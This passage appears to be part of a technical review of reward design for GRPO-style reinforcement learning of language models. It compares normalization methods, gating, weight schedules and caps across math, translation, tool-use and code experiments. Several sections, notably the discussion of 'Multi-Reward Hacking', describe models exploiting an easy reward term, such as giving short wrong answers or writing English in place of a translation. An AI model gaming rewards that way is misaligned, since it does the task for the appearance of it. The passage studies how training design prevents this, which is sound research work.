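The division also discards information about how much better one rollout is than another. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two rollouts and two equally weighted yes-or-no terms. The totals might be 0 and 1, 0 and 2, or 1 and 2. In all three cases, GRPO assigns advantages of −0.7071 and +0.7071 using the sample standard deviation, or −1 and +1 using the population version. A rollout that beats the other on both terms therefore gets the same advantage as one that beats it on only one.

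In groups of two, the weights determine which rollout gets the higher reward but don't affect how strongly the update favours it. With the 0.9 and 0.1 weights, two wrong answers that differ only in a tag therefore get the same advantages as a right answer paired with a wrong one.

Other distinctions disappear before the division, when the terms are added. If correctness and format have equal weights, a correct answer without tags has the same total as a wrong answer with them. *BalCapRL* (2026), which trains models to write image captions, proves in general that GRPO cannot distinguish two combinations of scores with the same weighted sum. Dropping the division separates the pairs in the two-rollout example, where the advantages become ±0.5 for totals of 0 and 1 and ±1 for totals of 0 and 2, but it does not help when the totals are equal. Liu and colleagues count how many different sets of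 advantages each method can produce, and find that dropping the division adds only a few as the number of rollouts or terms grows.

They propose normalizing each term separately before adding, which preserves many more distinctions, though not all. In one of their examples, three rollouts score 1, 1, 0 on one term and 0, 0, 1 on the other. Every total is 1, so GRPO learns nothing from them. With equal weights, separate normalization also gives each rollout a total of zero, because the second term's normalized scores are the negatives of the first's.

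### Alternative formulas

Several methods still compare rollouts within a group but change the divisor. In the table, R̄ is the group's mean reward and ρ is the correlation between two terms. The "average ratio" is the average format gap divided by the average correctness gap when all rollouts are wrong in 90% of groups and half are right in the other 10%. The nominal ratio is 0.11.

| Method | Advantage | Format gap, all-wrong | Format gap, half-right | Correctness gap, half-right | Average ratio |
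|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | (R − R̄) / σ | 2.31 | 0.22 | 1.99 | 10.5 |
| Dr. GRPO | R − R̄ | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.1 |
| MO-GRPO | Σ (rₖ − r̄ₖ) / sₖ | 2.31 | 2.31 | 2.00 | 11.5 |
| GDPO, before its batch step | Σ wₖ(rₖ − r̄ₖ) / sₖ | 0.23 | 0.23 | 1.80 | 1.3 |
| DVAO | (R − R̄) / Σ wₖsₖ | 2.31 | 0.20 | 1.82 | 11.5 |
| CorrGRPO | (R − R̄) / √(ΣΣ ρₖₗ) | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.64 | 1.5 |

The gaps can be compared across a row but not down a column, because the learning rate can compensate for a difference in overall size. None of the methods restores the average ratio to 0.11, because none can get information about correctness from a group with no correct answers.

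Dr. GRPO keeps the weights as written in every group. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch would also preserve their ratio, because all the groups would share one divisor.

MO-GRPO and GDPO both use decoupled normalization, in which each term has its own divisor. Ichihara and colleagues designed MO-GRPO to give every term about the same influence. If there are K uncorrelated terms, each has a correlation of 1/√K with the advantage. Multiplying a term by any positive number before normalization changes nothing, which they consider a benefit because designers don't need to match the scales of different graders. But it also means that a designer can't make correctness count nine times as much as format by weighting the terms inside the reward, because those weights cancel in every group, not only in the all-wrong ones. Ichihara and colleagues mention weighting the normalized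 terms as a possible extension.

GDPO applies the weights after normalizing each term, so the format gap in the all-wrong group is a tenth of 2.31. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026) show in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* that GDPO in effect gives each term a weight of w/s on each prompt, where w is the term's assigned weight and s is the standard deviation of its scores. A term therefore counts for more where its scores vary less. For example, when seven of eight rollouts have the right format, the one failure gets a normalized score of −2.65 and the seven successes get +0.38 each, a gap of 3.02. The gap is 2.00 when half the rollouts have the right format.

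For yes-or-no terms, the standard deviation in a group of eight is between 0.33 and 0.50 unless it is zero, so this magnification favours a nearly saturated term over an evenly split one by a factor of at most 1.5. Terms with partial credit have no such limit. If eight responses have length scores between 0.98 and 1.00, decoupled normalization stretches that difference to the same scale as the difference between right and wrong answers. Only the nominal weight can then reduce the length term's influence, and MO-GRPO has no weights after normalization. Verma warns that normalizing terms separately destroys the priority of correctness, and Verma's own runs with this method never beat a simpler baseline.

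After adding the weighted terms, GDPO divides all the advantages in the batch by their standard deviation. In the 90/10 mixture, this multiplies every advantage by about 3.3 and leaves their ratios unchanged. If every answer in the batch is wrong, however, the batch's standard deviation is proportional to the format weight, so the weight cancels and the format gap returns to 2.31. Liu and colleagues caution that a model may keep favouring a much easier term despite large differences in weight, and they suggest gating the easy term instead.

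Decoupled normalization does not remove the effect of covariance either. Olaleye and colleagues show that the covariance between a normalized term and the weighted sum equals the term's own weight plus, for every other term, that other term's weight times its correlation with the first. If format has a weight of 0.1, correctness has a weight of 0.9, and their correlation is 0.5, the covariance for format is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.55. Their method removes the correlations before adding the terms, but this can reverse the sign of the term with the smaller weight. For two terms with weights a and b, this happens when the correlation exceeds 2ab/(a² + b²). With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the threshold is only 0.22, and the example group from the first section exceeds it with a correlation of 0.38. For that group, the method would train the model to break the format. The format score did fall in one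 of their mathematics experiments.

*DVAO* (Jiang, Song and colleagues, 2026) starts from decoupled normalization and multiplies each normalized term by wₖsₖ/Σwₗsₗ, which is larger for terms with more spread. The sₖ in this weight cancels the sₖ in the term's divisor, so the advantage becomes (R − R̄)/Σwₗsₗ. GRPO has the same numerator but divides by the standard deviation of R. The standard deviation of a sum is never larger than the sum of the standard deviations, so DVAO's advantages are never larger in magnitude than GRPO's, as Jiang and colleagues prove. In the half-right group they are about 8% smaller. In the all-wrong group, only format has any spread, so the divisor is w·s for format and the weight cancels exactly as it does in GRPO. DVAO therefore steadies the size of the updates but leaves the balance between format and correctness almost unchanged in this example.

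CorrGRPO also keeps the numerator. Its divisor is the square root of the sum of all the correlations between terms, including each term's correlation of 1 with itself. Hu and colleagues set the entries for a constant term to zero. In the all-wrong group, the only nonzero entry is 1, so the format gap is 0.1, the nominal weight. In the half-right group, the two terms are uncorrelated and the sum is 2, so the divisor is √2 and both gaps shrink by about 30%. Groups where more terms vary count for somewhat less than they would in Dr. GRPO, which is why the average ratio is 1.5 and not 1.1. If the terms are positively correlated, the divisor grows and those groups count for even less. This slightly reduces the influence of correctness when the model mostly fails, because more terms vary in the groups where correctness varies.

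### Magnified grader noise

Dividing by the standard deviation rescales grading errors along with real differences between rollouts. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) models a reward as the true value of a response plus noise. If the noise is independent of the true values, the variance of the rewards is the variance of the true values plus the variance of the noise. Dividing by the standard deviation brings every group to the same scale without changing the ratio of noise to signal within it, so a group whose rewards differ almost entirely because of noise counts as much as one with clear differences in quality.

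Suppose a designer adds a style term with a weight of 0.1, scored by a language model whose noise has a standard deviation of 0.05. This adds noise of 0.005 to the reward. In a half-right group, where σ is about 0.45, the noise in the advantages is about 0.011, which is negligible next to the correctness gap of 1.99. If all eight answers are wrong and equally good in style and format, the noise is the only variation, and normalization scales it up to a standard deviation of 1. The update then favours whichever responses the judge overrated. Under GDPO, a style term without real differences would add noise of about 0.1 to every group before the batch step, including the half-right ones, compared with 0.005 under Dr. GRPO.

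Coarse scoring has a similar effect. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* considers a group of eight in which seven rewards are equal and one is a single step higher on the grader's scale. However small the step, the advantages are the same as for one success among seven failures. *RAGEN-2* (2026) states that, with division by the standard deviation, the mean squared error of the gradient estimate has a lower bound inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards, so the prompts whose rewards differ least get the noisiest updates.

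Li and colleagues left out the division to avoid magnifying noise, which helped with a noisy learned reward and made little difference with exact yes-or-no grading. *Uniworld-V2* (2025), which trains an image editor, filters the groups instead. Its judge often rates every image in a group above 0.95, and the small differences between those scores do not reliably indicate quality, so the trainer discards groups with a high mean and a low variance. That rule would not remove the all-wrong group in the example above, which has a low variance but a mean reward of only 0.075.

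## Experiments that lower or gate the easy term

If a model has learned brevity or format at the expense of correct answers, its designer can lower the weight of the easy term or gate it, so that brevity or format is rewarded only when the answer is correct. Liu and colleagues, who introduced GDPO at NVIDIA in January 2026, compared the two remedies on mathematics problems.

### A correct answer within 4,000 tokens

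The main runs used smaller models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 by training them to imitate its responses. The reward had two yes-or-no terms, one for a correct final answer and one for a response of at most 4,000 tokens. Each run lasted 500 steps on a set of 40,000 competition-level problems, with 512 problems per step and 16 rollouts per problem. Training cut responses off at 8,000 tokens, while the tests afterwards allowed 32,000.

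With equal weights, the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached nearly the maximum length score within about 100 steps under both GRPO and GDPO, while its correctness score dropped. Correctness then recovered, more fully under GDPO, but began to fall again under GRPO after about 400 steps.

The curves resemble the race between format and correctness described earlier, but starting pass rates cannot explain them. On four of the five test sets, the untrained model gave a correct answer more often than a short enough one. On AIME, 29.8% of its responses were correct and 8.5% stayed within the length limit. Length was therefore no easier than correctness at the start, but it was easier to improve. Stopping sooner, like following a format rule, carries over from one problem to all the others. It can also cut off reasoning that the model needed, which would explain why correctness fell rather than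 just improving more slowly.

### Lower weights and gates compared

On the 7-billion-parameter model, Liu and colleagues kept the weight of correctness at 1 and tried four weights for length, with and without a gate. These are the results on AIME:

| Length term | Weight | GRPO: correct | GRPO: over the limit | GDPO: correct | GDPO: over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ungated | 1.0 | 50.2% | 2.1% | 53.1% | 0.2% |
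| Ungated | 0.75 | 51.2% | 2.5% | 54.4% | 1.5% |
| Ungated | 0.5 | 52.1% | 2.3% | 53.8% | 0.8% |
| Ungated | 0.25 | 53.3% | 4.9% | 54.7% | 3.9% |
| Gated | 1.0 | 53.3% | 29.2% | 57.7% | 12.3% |
| Gated | 0.75 | 55.5% | 38.3% | 56.0% | 31.9% |
| Gated | 0.5 | 56.5% | 43.8% | 57.7% | 32.1% |
| Gated | 0.25 | 56.8% | 51.2% | 57.7% | 32.8% |

Before training, the model got 55.4% of answers right and exceeded the limit in 85.6% of its responses.

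Without the gate, halving the length weight barely changed how often responses exceeded the length limit. The rate clearly rose only at a weight of 0.25, and even then at least 95% of responses stayed within the limit. These results are the basis for the paper's warning about relying on weights when one term is much easier than another.

The cancellation of weights under GRPO does not seem to explain this result, because GDPO applies its weights after normalizing each term and its over-length rates were nearly as flat. A simpler explanation is that 500 steps are enough for the length term to saturate at any of these weights. If it saturates in about 100 steps at full weight and learning speed is proportional to the weight, it saturates in about 400 steps at a quarter of the weight. Measurements at the end of a run cannot show whether a lower weight had no effect or only slowed learning.

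Accuracy under GRPO did change with the weight, rising at each step from 50.2% to 53.3%. These differences are small for a 30-problem test, where each problem accounts for 3.3 percentage points.

### Why a gate works

In the example reward of nine parts correctness and one part format, the gated version is

R = 0.9 · correctness + 0.1 · correctness · format

With the gate, if all eight rollouts are wrong, each scores zero whatever its format, so the group contributes nothing to the policy update. Without the gate, the well-formatted rollouts in such a group had an advantage 2.31 higher than the others. In the half-right group, the gate stops format from raising the advantage of a wrong answer, but format still raises the advantage of a correct one by 0.20.

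Gating also changes which behaviour earns the most reward. In the earlier example of a format too strict to reason in, ignoring the format earned more reward only if the model then succeeded more than 11% of the time. With a gate, wrong answers earn nothing, so ignoring the format earns more at any success rate above zero.

Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, prove a more general version. Their model of training has a shortcut, a careful approach and an action that earns nothing. The shortcut always satisfies the easy term, and it satisfies the main term with probability η. The careful approach satisfies both terms with probability η. Otherwise it misses the easy term and satisfies the main one with probability ρ. If both terms have weight w, the shortcut earns more on average by

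(1 − η)(1 − ρ)w

This is positive whenever η and ρ are below 1, and the model then converges to the shortcut under GRPO, even if it starts out strongly favouring the careful approach. If the easy term is awarded only when the main term is satisfied, and ρ is above zero, the model converges to the careful approach from any starting point. The proof is for the average update, so it does not cover a run too short to sample any success.

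The theorem about the shortcut assumes equal weights. With unequal weights, the shortcut earns more reward on average when the easy term's weight exceeds ρ times the main term's weight. A safe weight therefore depends on how often the model succeeds when it tries. This fits the experiments of Li, Woo and colleagues, where a weight that was safe for one size of model failed for another. In their runs, however, lower weights only delayed the collapse, possibly because ρ is not fixed in a real model, which may get worse at the careful approach as it practises the shortcut.

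In one experiment, a 1.7-billion-parameter model was rewarded for correct answers and for responses under 200 tokens. Asked for the remainder when 46⁹²⁵ is divided by 21, the version trained on the sum of the two terms gave a wrong answer in eight tokens, while the gated version worked through the problem and got it right. For a 4-billion-parameter model, the share of problems solved at least once in four attempts was 22.0% with the sum and 58.1% with the gate. The gated model's responses were also 44% shorter than those of a model trained on correctness alone, so the brevity term still had an effect.

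### What a gate costs

A gated term gives the model no guidance where correct answers are rare, and the results for the length limit fit this pattern. With GRPO and equal weights, gating raised the share of over-length responses from 0.5% to 2.7% on MATH, where the untrained model already solved 93.6% of the problems, and from 2.1% to 29.2% on AIME, which is much harder.

Gating works better for a length term than for a format term when the grader needs the format to find the answer. If the grader counts an untagged answer as wrong, a model that rarely writes the tags almost never passes the gate. It then gets no separate reward for learning the tags, which the format term was meant to provide.

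A softer gate keeps some of the guidance. Verma replaced a five-term sum, which a search agent had learned to exploit, with a smooth gate based on the SiLU function, x/(1 + e^−x), so that the other terms gain influence gradually as correctness improves. *CONCUR* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026) uses a gate that caps the extra terms of a failing response at its main score, so a program that passes 40% of its tests can earn up to 0.4 for brevity. The cap only helps if the main term gives partial credit.

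The gate is also only as reliable as the check it uses. Gwak and Ritter's method has no reference answers and gives its bonus to responses that agree with the majority. If all the rollouts agree on a wrong answer, they all pass the gate, and the bonus alone determines which of them the update reinforces.

### Does gating remove the problem?

Liu and colleagues write that gating can "completely alleviate" the tendency to favour the easier term, but their results are more mixed. Correctness still dipped slightly early in the gated runs. Under GRPO with equal weights, gating raised accuracy on AIME from 50.2% to 53.3%. Lowering the length weight to 0.25 instead produced the same accuracy, with 4.9% of responses over length, against 29.2% with gating. Averaged over all five test sets, GRPO at full weight scored 68.3% with or without gating, but gating raised the share of over-length responses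 from 0.9% to 10.7%.

The case for gating is stronger under GDPO. With equal weights, gating raised average accuracy from 68.8% to 70.4% and the share of over-length responses from 0.2% to 4.9%. Every ungated run in the sweep was less accurate but also had fewer over-length responses. An ungated length weight below 0.25 might have reached a similar balance, but the sweep didn't test one. It also didn't include a run trained on correctness alone, which would have shown how much the length term still reduced accuracy.

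Filtering may account for part of the gain. Liu and colleagues used DAPO's filter, which discards groups with identical rewards and samples other problems to replace them. With a gate, every all-wrong group has identical rewards, so the filter replaces it with a group that contains at least one correct answer, whereas without a gate it keeps all-wrong groups whose length scores vary. The gated model therefore got more practice on problems it could sometimes solve, as well as a length term that applied only to correct answers.

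Liu and colleagues also found that the weights had more predictable effects after gating. Under GRPO, the over-length rate on AIME rose steadily from 29.2% to 51.2% as the length reward's weight fell. Under GDPO, it jumped from 12.3% to 31.9% at the first reduction and then barely changed.

Leng and colleagues identify a problem that a gate cannot fix. When every rollout in a group is correct, they all pass the gate, and the easy term is again the only one that varies. Suppose one of eight correct answers gets a lower length score than the rest. Under GDPO with equal weights, that answer's advantage before the batch step is −2.47, whether the length scores differ by 0.5 or 0.01. In a group where half the answers are wrong and the correct ones all have full length scores, a wrong answer's advantage is only −1.87. GDPO can therefore penalize a slightly long correct answer more than a wrong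 one.

To measure the effect, they trained three models on a mixture of mathematics, programming, instruction following and writing. Each task had a gated length term, and writing also had a gated score from a reward model. They trained with GDPO for 300 steps, with eight rollouts per prompt and equal weights on all reward terms. Late in the 4-billion-parameter model's run, all eight responses were correct in 16% of the mathematics groups that contributed to the update.

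Removing the gated terms raised that model's average mathematics score by 7.9 points, so the length term was still reducing accuracy considerably despite its gate. The gated terms did help with writing, where removing them lowered the score by 5.3 points. Halving their weight recovered much less of the loss in mathematics than removing them. This is expected, because in a group where every answer is correct, GDPO rescales the length differences before applying the weight, and length determines the ranking at any positive weight.

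The researchers' own method gives all the correct answers in a mathematics group the same length score, equal to their average. It raised the mathematics score by at least 6.3 points on all three models. On mathematics, however, this nearly removes the length term. The method strengthens the preference for correct answers over wrong ones but doesn't reward the shorter of two correct answers, and the length scores of correct answers fell accordingly. PAPO, another method in the comparison, instead uses the extra term only to rank correct answers. It had the lowest mathematics score of the seven existing methods on every model. Both results suggest that the remaining harm comes from ranking correct answers by length.

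The two sets of experiments are compatible. The collapse that Li, Woo and colleagues observed happened because the model earned points for short wrong answers, and a gate prevents this. But the length term can still shorten correct solutions, and a model that learns to be brief on problems it has mastered may then also be brief on problems that need longer reasoning.

### Rewards for intermediate answers

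Gating also helps with terms for partial progress. In *Interleaved Reasoning for Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Qiu and colleagues (2025) trained models to state intermediate answers while solving multi-step problems. A correct intermediate answer is usually easier to reach than a correct final one. They rewarded correct intermediate answers only if the final answer was correct, the format was valid, and accuracy had not fallen noticeably from the previous batch to the current one. The rewards for format and the final answer always applied.

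| Reward for intermediate answers | Average accuracy, five test sets |
|---|---|
| None | 41.6% |
| Paid directly | 39.2% |
| Conditional, partial credit | 47.8% |
| Conditional, all steps must be correct | 48.9% |
| Conditional, earlier steps earn more | 50.1% |

The model had 1.5 billion parameters, and the gain was largest on logic puzzles, where accuracy was 31.3% with the direct reward and 53.3% with the best conditional reward. These runs used PPO, which does not divide by a group's standard deviation, so an ungated term can do harm even without group normalization, as plain policy-gradient theory suggests. Xie and colleagues applied the three conditions together, so the comparison does not show which mattered most.

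### Weights that change during training

A schedule can give the easy term more weight early in training, when it helps the model get started, and less later. *ToolRL* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025) tested this on models learning to call external software. The standard reward had a format term worth 0 to 1 and a correctness term worth −3 to 3. The last three columns give overall accuracy on a tool-use benchmark for two Qwen models and one Llama model.

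| Reward | Format range | Correctness range | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 3B | Llama 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0 to 1 | −3 to 3 | 46.2% | 53.0% | 44.1% |
| Equal maximum | 0 to 1 | −1 to 1 | 39.5% | 51.8% | 42.5% |
| Abrupt switch at step 30 | 0 to 1, then 0 to 0.5 | −1 to 1, then −3 to 3 | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.3% |
| Gradual shift | −2 to 2, narrowing to −1 to 1 | −2 to 2, widening to −3 to 3 | 45.7% | 53.8% | 46.9% |

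The gradual shift beat the standard reward on two of the three models, and the abrupt switch did worst on all three. *ToolRL* attributes the difference to the smoothness of the change, but the rewards also differed in the nominal share they gave format. The range of correctness was six times that of format in the standard reward but only one to three times in the gradual schedule, so the gradual schedule gave format a larger share throughout. The abrupt switch ended with the smallest share for format, whose range was one-twelfth that of correctness, and still produced the lowest scores.

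Saturation is a partial explanation. The switch was set at step 30 because format had usually improved a great deal by then. Once nearly all rollouts in a group have the right format, reducing the format weight has little effect. For the smallest model, much of the difference between rewards also came from a single skill, recognizing that none of the available tools fits the request. Its score on that skill was 56.4% with the standard reward and 10.6% with the abrupt switch, while its accuracy on one basic category of tool calls stayed at about 78%.

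*Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (Chen, van Krieken and colleagues, 2026) combines a schedule with a gate. Its model summarizes an image as a list of relations between objects, then answers a question from that list alone. The model earns a reward for a short list only if the answer is correct. The penalty on length rises from zero to full strength over the first 30% of training, so that the model learns to write a usable list before it has to shorten it. Over the same period, the weights on answering directly from the image and on the format term for that answer fall from one to zero. The design follows the theory closely, but no experiment isolates the schedule's contribution.

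Leng and colleagues also tested SAW, a method that adjusts each term's weight according to how much its scores vary relative to their average in the current batch. On mathematics, SAW scored within about a point of GDPO on all three models, far below the runs that removed the gated terms. When every response in a group is correct, the easy term alone still determines their ranking, even after its weight is rescaled for the whole batch.

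### Targets and caps

A designer often wants a term to be good enough rather than as high as possible. Constrained methods express this with a target for each secondary term. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) describes a version for GRPO that calculates a separate advantage for each term and adds them with changing weights. Each secondary weight λ starts at zero, and after every batch the trainer updates it to

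λ ← max(0, λ + η(c − r̄))

where c is the target, r̄ is the term's average score in the batch and η here is a step size. The weight rises while the term is below its target and falls once it is above. With a target of 0.9 and a step size of 0.1, a format score of 0.5 adds 0.04 to the weight at each step, but a score of 0.95 subtracts only 0.005. A weight built up over ten steps thus takes 80 to return to zero, and format can keep its influence long after it has become good enough.

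If the trainer adds the terms before normalizing, the cancellation described earlier can prevent an increase in a weight from having any effect. In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) aimed to make increases in these weights enforce the constraints more strongly. Constrained methods lost substantial accuracy in the experiments by Li, Woo and colleagues.

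Another way to limit an easy term is to cap it, so that improvement beyond a certain point earns no extra reward. The 4,000-token limit does this, since a response of 1,000 tokens earns no more than one of 3,999. Once every response is within the limit, the term drops out of the GRPO advantage, as *Goldilocks RL* (2026) proves for any extra term that becomes constant. A nearly constant term can still affect the advantage. If 99% of responses are within the limit, about 15% of groups of 16 still contain at least one that exceeds it, and a single overlong response in an all-wrong group gets an advantage of −3.87.

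A cap also does not correct a badly chosen target. In another experiment, Qian and colleagues rewarded reasoning in proportion to its length, up to a cap of 512 tokens. The reasoning grew longer, but accuracy fell from 46.2% to 33.2% on the smallest model and from 53.0% to 48.9% on the larger Qwen model, and rose slightly on Llama. They then raised the target gradually from 512 to 1,024 tokens, which kept the term from saturating. Accuracy on the smallest model fell further, to 28.5%, and the other two models also did worse than with the fixed cap.

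## Experiments that change the normalization

Changing the normalization alters how the trainer converts rewards into advantages but leaves the reward itself unchanged. Researchers have compared GRPO with its variants on translation, tool use, code and mathematics. Most were testing their own methods on models of at most 8 billion parameters, often with one run per setting, and some of the results conflict.

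### A slot machine with three noise levels

Ichihara and colleagues began with the 50-armed slot machine described earlier, whose three rewards carry noise with standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. A small neural network sampled eight arms at a time over 5,000 steps, with five random seeds. MO-GRPO, which normalizes each reward separately, found good arms sooner than GRPO or Dr. GRPO. Those two learned the less noisy rewards slowly or not at all.

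The difficulty here comes from noise, not from an easy term winning. The expected values of the three rewards rise and fall together, so the best arm for one is the best arm for all. Across randomly picked arms, the expected total reward has a standard deviation of 2.9, while the noise in the total is about 9.1. Dividing each reward by its own standard deviation before adding them changes these figures to about 1.6 and 0.7, because it shrinks the noisiest reward most. Dr. GRPO adds up the same raw rewards as GRPO, so it has the same signal-to-noise ratio.

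### Translations that stop being translations

The translation experiments bear more directly on the problem of an easy term. Ichihara and colleagues trained three models of about 3 billion parameters to translate English into Japanese, with equal weights on two scores. BLEURT measures accuracy by comparing a translation with a reference, and jReadability measures how easy the Japanese is to read. GPT-4o-mini then compared the trained models' translations with the untrained model's, and this comparison was not used in training.

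| Model | Training | Accuracy | Readability | Judge's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarashina | None | 0.66 | 0.70 | 50.0% |
| Sarashina | GRPO | 0.62 | 0.86 | 66.0% |
| Sarashina | Dr. GRPO | 0.67 | 0.73 | 68.4% |
| Sarashina | MO-GRPO | 0.69 | 0.76 | 76.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | None | 0.67 | 0.66 | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5 | GRPO | 0.65 | 0.74 | 53.0% |
| Qwen2.5 | Dr. GRPO | 0.67 | 0.66 | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5 | MO-GRPO | 0.67 | 0.67 | 88.8% |
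| Llama 3.2 | None | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50.0% |
| Llama 3.2 | GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| Llama 3.2 | Dr. GRPO | 0.63 | 0.77 | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.2 | MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

GRPO raised readability and lowered accuracy on all three models. In one example, Llama reworded the English sentence in simpler English and wrote no Japanese. The readability formula gave this output 0.99 and MO-GRPO's Japanese version 0.40.

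Differences in spread can explain the direction of the shift. Across the test sentences, readability scores varied 2.2 to 3.4 times as much as accuracy scores, depending on the model and the type of text. If the ratio is 3 within a group and the two terms are uncorrelated, readability correlates at 0.95 with the advantage and accuracy at 0.32.

English–Chinese translation helps separate the effects of spread and division. Before training, 14.7% of Llama's outputs were not in Chinese. The share rose to 68.7% under GRPO and 70.7% under Dr. GRPO, but fell to 5.6% under MO-GRPO. Removing the division, as Dr. GRPO does, did not help in Chinese, although it had softened the shift in Japanese. The penalty for drifting from the original model may explain the difference. Japanese readability scores varied by about 0.2, so the advantages are roughly a fifth as large without the division, and the fixed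 penalty holds the model back more. Chinese readability scores varied by 1 or more, so the division makes little difference.

Penalizing text in the wrong language worked almost as well as changing the normalization. When Ichihara and colleagues added a large penalty for it, non-Chinese outputs fell to 1.2% under GRPO and 0.6% under MO-GRPO. The judge's win rate rose from 33.2% to 71.5% under GRPO and from 71.7% to 74.0% under MO-GRPO.

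The researchers also tried scaling each score by a fixed mean and standard deviation, estimated on older data, throughout training. This amounts to choosing better weights, and the model no longer gave up accuracy for readability. Better weights can prevent that tradeoff here because both scores usually vary in every group. In the NVIDIA length experiments, by contrast, many groups probably varied in only one term.

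The trade-off did not appear on Qwen2.5-7B, where GRPO raised readability from 0.66 to 0.69 and left accuracy at 0.68. It was milder with smaller groups. On Sarashina, GRPO slightly improved both scores with two rollouts per prompt, but with six it raised readability to 0.87 and lowered accuracy to 0.64.

When two terms oppose each other, giving them equal influence can keep either from improving much. In a test on general instructions, one term was a learned quality score that tends to favour long responses, and the other rewarded staying close to a reference length. GRPO raised Qwen's quality score from 5.55 to 5.81 but lowered its length score from 0.42 to 0.36. MO-GRPO ended at 5.51 and 0.44, close to the starting scores. Ichihara and colleagues regard this as the right outcome, but a designer who cared mainly about quality would not.

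### Tool calls: a format term that lost

Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on tool calling with the standard ToolRL reward, in which format is worth 0 to 1 and correctness −3 to 3. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct five times with each method, for 100 steps with four rollouts per prompt. The averages on a tool-use benchmark were:

| Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
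| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

Without the division, the model matched GDPO's correctness reward in training and exceeded GRPO's, but never learned the format. It satisfied the format rule in fewer than one response in twenty, even though such a rule looks like an easy term. At that pass rate, only about 18% of groups of four contain both well-formatted and badly formatted responses.

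Correctness was easier to learn because it gives partial credit. For example, a call to one tool with two parameters scores −1.5 if only the tool name is right, 0 if the parameter names are also right, 1.5 if one value is correct as well, and 3 if both values are. Almost any improvement in the call is therefore worth more than the entire format term.

These ranges are the same with and without the division, so they alone cannot explain the difference. The division does change how much each group counts. Suppose four responses contain equally good calls and only one is well formatted. Without the division, their squared advantages add up to 0.75. In a group where two calls score −1.5, two score 1.5 and the format is constant, the total is 9, or 12 times as much. With the division, both groups have the same total. This magnifies the format signal, which lets format crowd out correctness in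 other settings but can also help the model learn a format term that is hard and has a small range.

Even so, a neglected term should have stayed near 4.7%, but this one dropped to zero. Training may have discouraged the correct format, for instance because responses with the best calls tended to omit a required part. Or the model may have settled on one layout that happened to be wrong. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to unstable training.

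The advantage of GDPO over GRPO was smaller on the 3-billion-parameter model, which started with 58.4% correct format and reached 82.2% with GDPO and 81.6% with GRPO. Jiang and colleagues measured a starting format rate of only 5.7% for the same model on a later version of the benchmark. Whether format is easy can therefore depend on the test prompts and exactly how format is checked.

### Code: running and passing

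Programming has a natural easy term, since a program can run without errors and still give wrong answers. Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model on 24,000 coding problems, with a term for the share of tests passed and a length term that paid only when every test passed. They then added a third term for running without errors. These are averages over four test sets:

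| Training | Tests passed | Over the length limit | Programs with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5% | 79.4% | 34.8% |
| GRPO, two terms | 60.9% | 12.3% | 21.0% |
| GDPO, two terms | 63.4% | 12.1% | 19.6% |
| GRPO, three terms | 61.9% | 15.5% | 14.2% |
| GDPO, three terms | 62.0% | 12.1% | 12.8% |

The new term reduced errors under both methods. It did not hurt the pass rate under GRPO, probably because a program has to run before it can pass a test. Under GDPO the pass rate fell by 1.4 points, which removed most of its lead over GRPO. GDPO still had fewer overlong responses and fewer errors.

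Hu and colleagues tested CorrGRPO with a reward that has more terms. It gives 0.05 each for format, valid syntax and successful compilation, 0.25 for running, 0.60 for passing every test, and up to 0.30 for structural similarity to a reference solution. A program that passes can earn up to 0.20 more for speed. A program that runs but fails a test can therefore earn up to 0.70 of the 1.50 points. They trained four sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder on 2,641 LeetCode problems and tested them on another 228.

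| Model | Measure | None | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | Runs | 61.4% | 87.7% | 88.6% | 89.0% |
| 0.5B | Passes | 1.8% | 3.1% | 3.5% | 3.9% |
| 1.5B | Runs | 75.4% | 84.2% | 85.1% | 86.8% |
| 1.5B | Passes | 3.1% | 6.6% | 7.0% | 8.8% |
| 3B | Runs | 77.6% | 83.8% | 83.8% | 81.6% |
| 3B | Passes | 7.5% | 12.3% | 11.0% | 14.5% |
| 7B | Runs | 80.7% | 85.5% | 84.2% | 80.7% |
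| 7B | Passes | 14.9% | 15.8% | 16.2% | 24.1% |

GRPO greatly increased the share of the smallest model's programs that ran, but raised its pass rate by little more than one point. CorrGRPO raised the largest model's pass rate by nine points without changing the share of its programs that ran.

CorrGRPO leaves the balance between terms within each group unchanged, so any benefit must come from changing how much each group contributes to the update. When only one term varies within a group, CorrGRPO preserves that term's weight, which GRPO cancels. CorrGRPO's advantage gap is therefore 0.25 between responses that differ only in whether the code runs, and 0.60 between those that differ only in whether it passes. Dr. GRPO would give the same numbers, but the coding experiments did not include it.

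The nine-point lead is less impressive given other results from Hu and colleagues, which show that GRPO's 15.8% was a weak baseline. The 7-billion-parameter model reached 20.2% with DAPO combined with GRPO's usual normalization and a filter that removes groups in which the passing term does not vary. It reached 21.9% with CISPO, which also keeps the usual normalization but changes how the trainer limits updates. On the three smaller models, CorrGRPO's lead over GRPO is two to five problems out of 228.

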